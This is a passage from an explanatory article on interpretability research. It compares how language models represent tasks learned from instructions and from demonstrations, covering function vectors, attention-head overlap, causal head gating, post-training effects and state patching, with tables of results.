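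Demonstrations are *ambiguous* if they fit several plausible rules and *identifying* if they point to one. In one experiment, two Qwen3 models had to name the sport associated with a country. The identifying demonstrations paired countries with distinctive national or traditional sports, and the ambiguous ones paired them with sports whose link to the country several rules could explain. The test questions came from the same list in both conditions.

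| Demonstrations in the prompt | Larger model, ambiguous | Larger model, identifying | Smaller model, ambiguous | Smaller model, identifying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 26.5% | 42.1% | 12.2% | 17.6% |
| 4 | 26.7% | 54.2% | 15.1% | 41.0% |
| 8 | 20.2% | 60.2% | 16.4% | 55.9% |

Adding demonstrations helped a lot when they identified the rule, but hardly at all when they were ambiguous. Each kind came from a pool of only ten pairs, so the particular sports may have affected the results. However, identifying pairs also worked better when the task was to match companies with people such as their founders. The prompts didn't state the rule, so the experiment doesn't show how many demonstrations a phrase like "traditional sport" would have replaced.

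Tong and colleagues also tested this with tasks whose ambiguity they could control exactly. They trained small transformers to work out whether a set of examples showed addition, subtraction or multiplication modulo 17, where the answer is the remainder after division by 17. The pair (0, 0) gives 0 under all three operations, so it doesn't help tell them apart. With eight examples, the average error was 6% when every example distinguished the operations. When only about a quarter did, the average error was 45% with eight examples and still 13% with 32.

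Their theory describes how such evidence competes with a misleading instruction. Under its assumptions, the error after N demonstrations is roughly bounded by

β · e^(−αN + S)

where β is a constant, α is the evidence each demonstration provides against the closest rival task, and S is how strongly the instruction pushes the model towards a rival. One misleading instruction makes S larger but leaves it fixed, so enough demonstrations will outweigh it. If every demonstration comes with a different misleading instruction, S can grow along with N.

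They tested this idea by giving the Qwen3 models sums with the wrong symbol, for example 123 × 456 = 579. When every demonstration used ×, the models became more confident in the correct sum with more demonstrations. When the symbol changed at random between ×, / and −, their confidence stayed low and unstable, even with 50 demonstrations. The test used only one question with a fixed answer, so it illustrates the theory but is weak evidence for it.

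So a description isn't worth a fixed number of demonstrations, even for a single task. The formula c + d + 1 assumes random inputs. If the demonstrations were equally informative about every hidden number, the description would be worth c of them, or 100 instead of 106 in the main example. But when every demonstration fits two rules, as with the moon and the star in the card game, no number of them can replace the description.

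## Whether instructions and demonstrations produce the same internal state

An instruction and a set of demonstrations can lead a language model to the same answer without putting it in the same internal state. For example, a prompt could give the instruction "Map a country to its capital city" and then ask about Egypt, or it could first pair Japan with Tokyo, Chile with Santiago and France with Paris. Both prompts should produce "Cairo". Lampinen and McClelland built their network to turn examples and words into the same kind of task representation, but nobody designs language models this way, so researchers have to compare a model's internal states to find out whether the two prompts produce the same one.

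In *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) compared instructions and demonstrations in 12 models with 1 to 8 billion weights. They used 50 datasets of simple tasks, such as finding antonyms, translating single words and picking the fruit from a list. They concluded that the two kinds of prompt rely on mostly different parts of a model, with some overlap.

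### Extracting a function vector

Each layer of a transformer contains several *attention heads*, small components that gather information from earlier tokens. Each head adds its output, a list of numbers, to a running total that later layers take as input.

A *function vector* combines the outputs of a few heads into one list of numbers. Adding it to the running total can make the model perform a task that its prompt doesn't mention. Todd and colleagues had developed a way to extract such vectors from demonstrations, and Davidson and colleagues adapted it to instructions:

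1. Run the model on 100 prompts that lead it to the right answer, and average each head's output at the last token.
2. Prepare prompts that carry no information about the task. With demonstrations, it is enough to shuffle the answers, so that Japan might go with Santiago.
3. In these prompts, replace one head's output with its average from step 1, and measure how much more probable the right answer becomes.
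4. Do this for every head, and keep the 20 that help most across all the tasks.
5. Add up these heads' averages for the task in question.

If āₕ is the average output of head h, then for the question about Egypt

score(h) = P(Cairo, with the output of h set to āₕ) − P(Cairo)

and the function vector is the sum of āₕ over the 20 heads with the highest scores.

Shuffling the words of an instruction would still leave clues about the task, so Davidson and colleagues instead made three kinds of uninformative text, with about the same length and probability as the real instructions. The first was random tokens. The second came from a collection of ordinary texts, for example "Based in Toledo" in place of "Create an opposing term". The third was an instruction for a different task, such as "Change to past state". Because the third kind is still an instruction, using it should pick out heads that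 respond to the particular task, whereas the other two may also pick out heads that respond to any instruction. All three led to similar sets of heads, and the researchers averaged the scores.

### Few heads in common

To test the instruction vectors, the researchers gave each model a question with no instruction and added the vector about a third of the way through its layers. In the best models, accuracy rose from below 20% to above 50%. That is a large effect for a single vector, but the same models did much better when the prompt included the instruction. The next table shows average accuracies without any added vector.

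| Model | Question only | With an instruction | With ten demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, instruction-tuned | 10.7% | 83.3% | 79.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 12.8% | 76.7% | 82.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | 7.7% | 85.1% | 84.6% |
| OLMo 2 7B, base | 16.9% | 82.4% | 72.9% |
| OLMo 2 7B, final version | 14.7% | 83.6% | 77.4% |

(The instructions are the five that worked best for each model and task, out of a few hundred that a much larger model wrote.)

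The top 20 heads for instructions and the top 20 for demonstrations had only 7 in common in the Llama models with 3 billion weights, and only 4 in those with 8 billion. This is still far more than chance would produce, since two random sets of 20 from the smaller models' 672 heads would share fewer than one on average.

The top heads for demonstrations also had larger effects than the top heads for instructions, on average about two to five times as large in the four main Llama models. Davidson and colleagues infer that the processing that identifies a task from instructions is spread over more heads. If so, a list of 20 heads captures less of that processing, and comparing the two lists may understate how much the mechanisms have in common.

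The researchers also built mixed vectors by finding heads with one kind of prompt and averaging those heads' outputs on the other. If both kinds of prompt used the same mechanism, it shouldn't matter which kind was used to find the heads. In most comparisons, heads found with instructions worked better with outputs from demonstrations than heads found with demonstrations did with outputs from instructions. Instructions therefore seem to rely on heads that also play a minor part in learning from demonstrations, while the main heads for demonstrations are less useful for instructions.

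Adding both vectors usually improved accuracy more than adding either one alone, possibly because they carried different information. That would fit the calculations in the previous section, where a description and demonstrations could each supply what the other lacked. But in some models, adding the same vector twice worked about as well, so some of the gain may have come from steering the model more strongly towards the task.

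A different method also suggests that the mechanisms are separable. In *Causal Head Gating*, Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025) gave each head of the instruction-tuned 3-billion-weight Llama model an adjustable gate that could weaken or block its output. They trained the gates on five tasks to make the model fail with demonstrations but still succeed with instructions, or the reverse. They then tested the gates on a sixth task. The table shows the results when the sixth task was to give the plural of a noun.

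| Gates | Accuracy with demonstrations | Accuracy with an instruction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 98% |
| Trained to preserve demonstrations | 92% | 0% |
| Trained to preserve instructions | 0% | 21% |

The separation was clean in only one direction. The model kept most of its ability to use demonstrations on four of the six tasks and most of its ability to use instructions on three. The instruction prompts also included one demonstration, so they didn't test learning from words alone.

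Nam and colleagues trained the gates to separate the two abilities, so their result shows that the abilities can be separated, at least for some tasks, but not that they normally work separately. They also found that a model usually has several sets of heads, with little overlap, that can each support the same task. Two prompts could therefore use different heads and still lead to the same computation.

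### What post-training adds

A *base model* has only been through pretraining. *Post-training* then teaches it to follow instructions and hold conversations. This often starts with fine-tuning on good responses, followed by *preference optimisation*, in which the model learns to favour the better of two responses. Some models then go through reinforcement learning.

OLMo 2's developers released a version of the model from each stage of training, which let Davidson and colleagues see where the change happens. Vectors from demonstrations worked in every version, including the base model. Instruction vectors worked less well in the base model and improved after fine-tuning and again after preference optimisation. The final stage, reinforcement learning, made little difference.

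Given their own accuracy figures, Davidson and colleagues seem to go too far in saying that following instructions requires post-training. They consider learning from demonstrations more basic to language models. With instructions, the base version of OLMo 2 scored 82.4% and the final version 83.6%, as the earlier table shows. Choosing the best instructions for each model may have raised the base model's score, but it could clearly follow simple ones. On these tasks, post-training changed the instruction vectors much more than it changed the answers.

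Some base models can also use better instruction vectors than the ones they produce themselves. When the researchers added instruction vectors from post-trained models to the corresponding base models, accuracy rose substantially in three base models, nearly to the level of the post-trained models. In the Llama 3.2 models, the vectors had little effect or made accuracy slightly worse.

Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues (2026) offer a possible explanation in *Patches of Nonlinearity*. They gave OLMo 2 pairs of tasks with the same question but different instructions, such as to give an animal's usual colour or to say whether it can fly. They recorded the model's state at the last token of the instruction, which came before the question, and copied it into a prompt without the instruction. This made the right answer rank higher, so the model had already summarised the instruction by that token.

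The base models formed such summaries too, but according to Bigoulaeva and colleagues, only instruction tuning enabled the summaries to select the right pathway through the later layers. That would explain why a base model can benefit from a post-trained model's vector.

### Heads that name the task

*Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence for a shared representation. The researchers looked for attention heads whose outputs, when converted into words, describe the task. In the instruction-tuned Llama model with 8 billion weights, one such head produced "cities" both for "The capital city of Japan is" and for a list pairing England with London and Korea with Seoul. The list doesn't contain the word "city", so the head wasn't just copying it.

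On average across 17 tasks, 73% of these heads were the same for instructions and demonstrations. The model was one of those in which Davidson and colleagues had found only 4 shared heads out of 20. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because Yang and colleagues used a generous test. A head qualified for one kind of prompt if, in at least 10% of those prompts, at least one of the ten words closest to its output was on a list of terms for the task.

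A second experiment is therefore more important. The researchers averaged these heads' outputs over one kind of prompt and inserted the result into a prompt containing only "Japan:". Outputs from instructions and from demonstrations improved accuracy by similar amounts. Outputs from a related task, naming a country's currency, did not have the same effect. So the heads seem to carry a similar signal about the task whether the model learned the task from instructions or demonstrations.

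The strength of this signal helps explain why some prompts work better than others. In 14 of the 17 tasks, as the prompt included more demonstrations, accuracy rose along with the number of active heads or the strength of their outputs. Ambiguous demonstrations weakened the signal. One prompt paired Siri with Apple and the missile Hwasong-6 with North Korea, then asked about the Bluesmobile, a car from a film. The model answered "America" instead of "Dodge". In such prompts, the heads for naming the producer were less active and those for naming the country more active.

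These heads are only part of the mechanism, accounting for between 10% and 90% of performance depending on the task. Yang and colleagues agree that function vectors still differ between instructions and demonstrations. Their method also favours tasks with an obvious one-word name.

Function vectors usually can't be read as words. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) found that even vectors producing the right answer more than 90% of the time didn't correspond to any coherent set of words. A search for heads whose outputs can be read as the task's name would therefore tend to miss what function vectors contain.

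### Differences between demonstrations

Function vectors for the same relation can differ even when both prompts contain demonstrations. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, extracted function vectors from open questions in English, open questions in French or Spanish, and multiple-choice questions in English. For a relation such as "opposite", the vector from open questions was almost unrelated to the vector from multiple-choice questions.

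The researchers also made *concept vectors* by selecting heads whose outputs were similar whenever the relation was the same, whatever the format, and adding up those outputs. These heads were almost entirely different from those selected the first way. In one test, the prompt mixed pairs of opposites with French translations and ended with "salty". The table shows which token gained the most probability, in percentage points, when the researchers added each vector for "opposite" to a Llama model with 70 billion weights.

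| Source of the vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open questions in English | "sweet" (+56) | "sweet" (+49) |
| Open questions in French | start of a French word (+31) | "sweet" (+54) |
| Multiple-choice questions | opening bracket (+53) | "sweet" (+35) |

The function vectors encoded the format as well as the relation. Concept vectors were more consistent across formats but usually had weaker effects. Opiełka and colleagues didn't test instructions, but their results limit what Davidson and colleagues' comparison can show. If two sets of demonstrations can produce very different function vectors, a difference between instructions and demonstrations may largely reflect the format of the prompt. Using the larger model didn't remove this problem.

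Smaller changes in wording matter less. Nadaf tested vectors from demonstrations across eight phrasings of each task, such as "The opposite of X is" and "antonym(X) =". For the tasks where the vectors worked best, using a vector with a new phrasing lowered accuracy by less than ten percentage points. But every phrasing contained a word that identified the task, so these prompts combined demonstrations with a brief description.

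### Comparing the whole state

Another approach is to copy a model's entire state at one token and layer, without choosing any heads. Luo, Darrell and Bar (2024), in *Vision-Language Models Create Cross-Modal Task Representations*, did this with models that handle both text and images. One of their six tasks was to name the young of an animal shown in a picture. A state taken from a written instruction worked about as well as one taken from five text demonstrations.

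Luo and colleagues conclude that different ways of specifying a task lead to similar representations, but similar accuracy alone is weak evidence for this. Averaging the states produced by the instruction and the demonstrations improved accuracy by 18% over the demonstrations alone. Unlike adding two vectors, averaging them doesn't steer the model more strongly towards the task, so the gain suggests that the states contained partly different information. The researchers suspect that the instruction defined the task more generally, while the demonstrations clarified the form of the answer.

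They also inserted the state from an instruction into prompts that already asked for something else. When both tasks were questions about a picture, the model switched to the new task 36% of the time, compared with 9% when the new instruction was in the system prompt. They didn't repeat this test with states from demonstrations, so the results don't show whether states from instructions or from demonstrations are better at changing what a model is doing.

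The choice of token can affect such comparisons too. In *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025) gave Gemma 3 models lists of demonstrations. A simple classifier could identify which of 14 tasks a model was doing from its internal state at tokens throughout the list. But a state that could make the model perform the task in another prompt appeared only at certain tokens, especially the colon before an answer. For two counting tasks, that state recovered less than half of the accuracy the model had with demonstrations.

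Davidson and colleagues measured both kinds of prompt at the last token, whereas Bigoulaeva and colleagues found a usable summary at the end of the instruction. Bigoulaeva and colleagues also found that copying the state from two layers at once could help more than the combined gains from copying each layer separately. A method that scores one head at a time can therefore undervalue heads that work mainly in combination. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out a common representation that their method missed.
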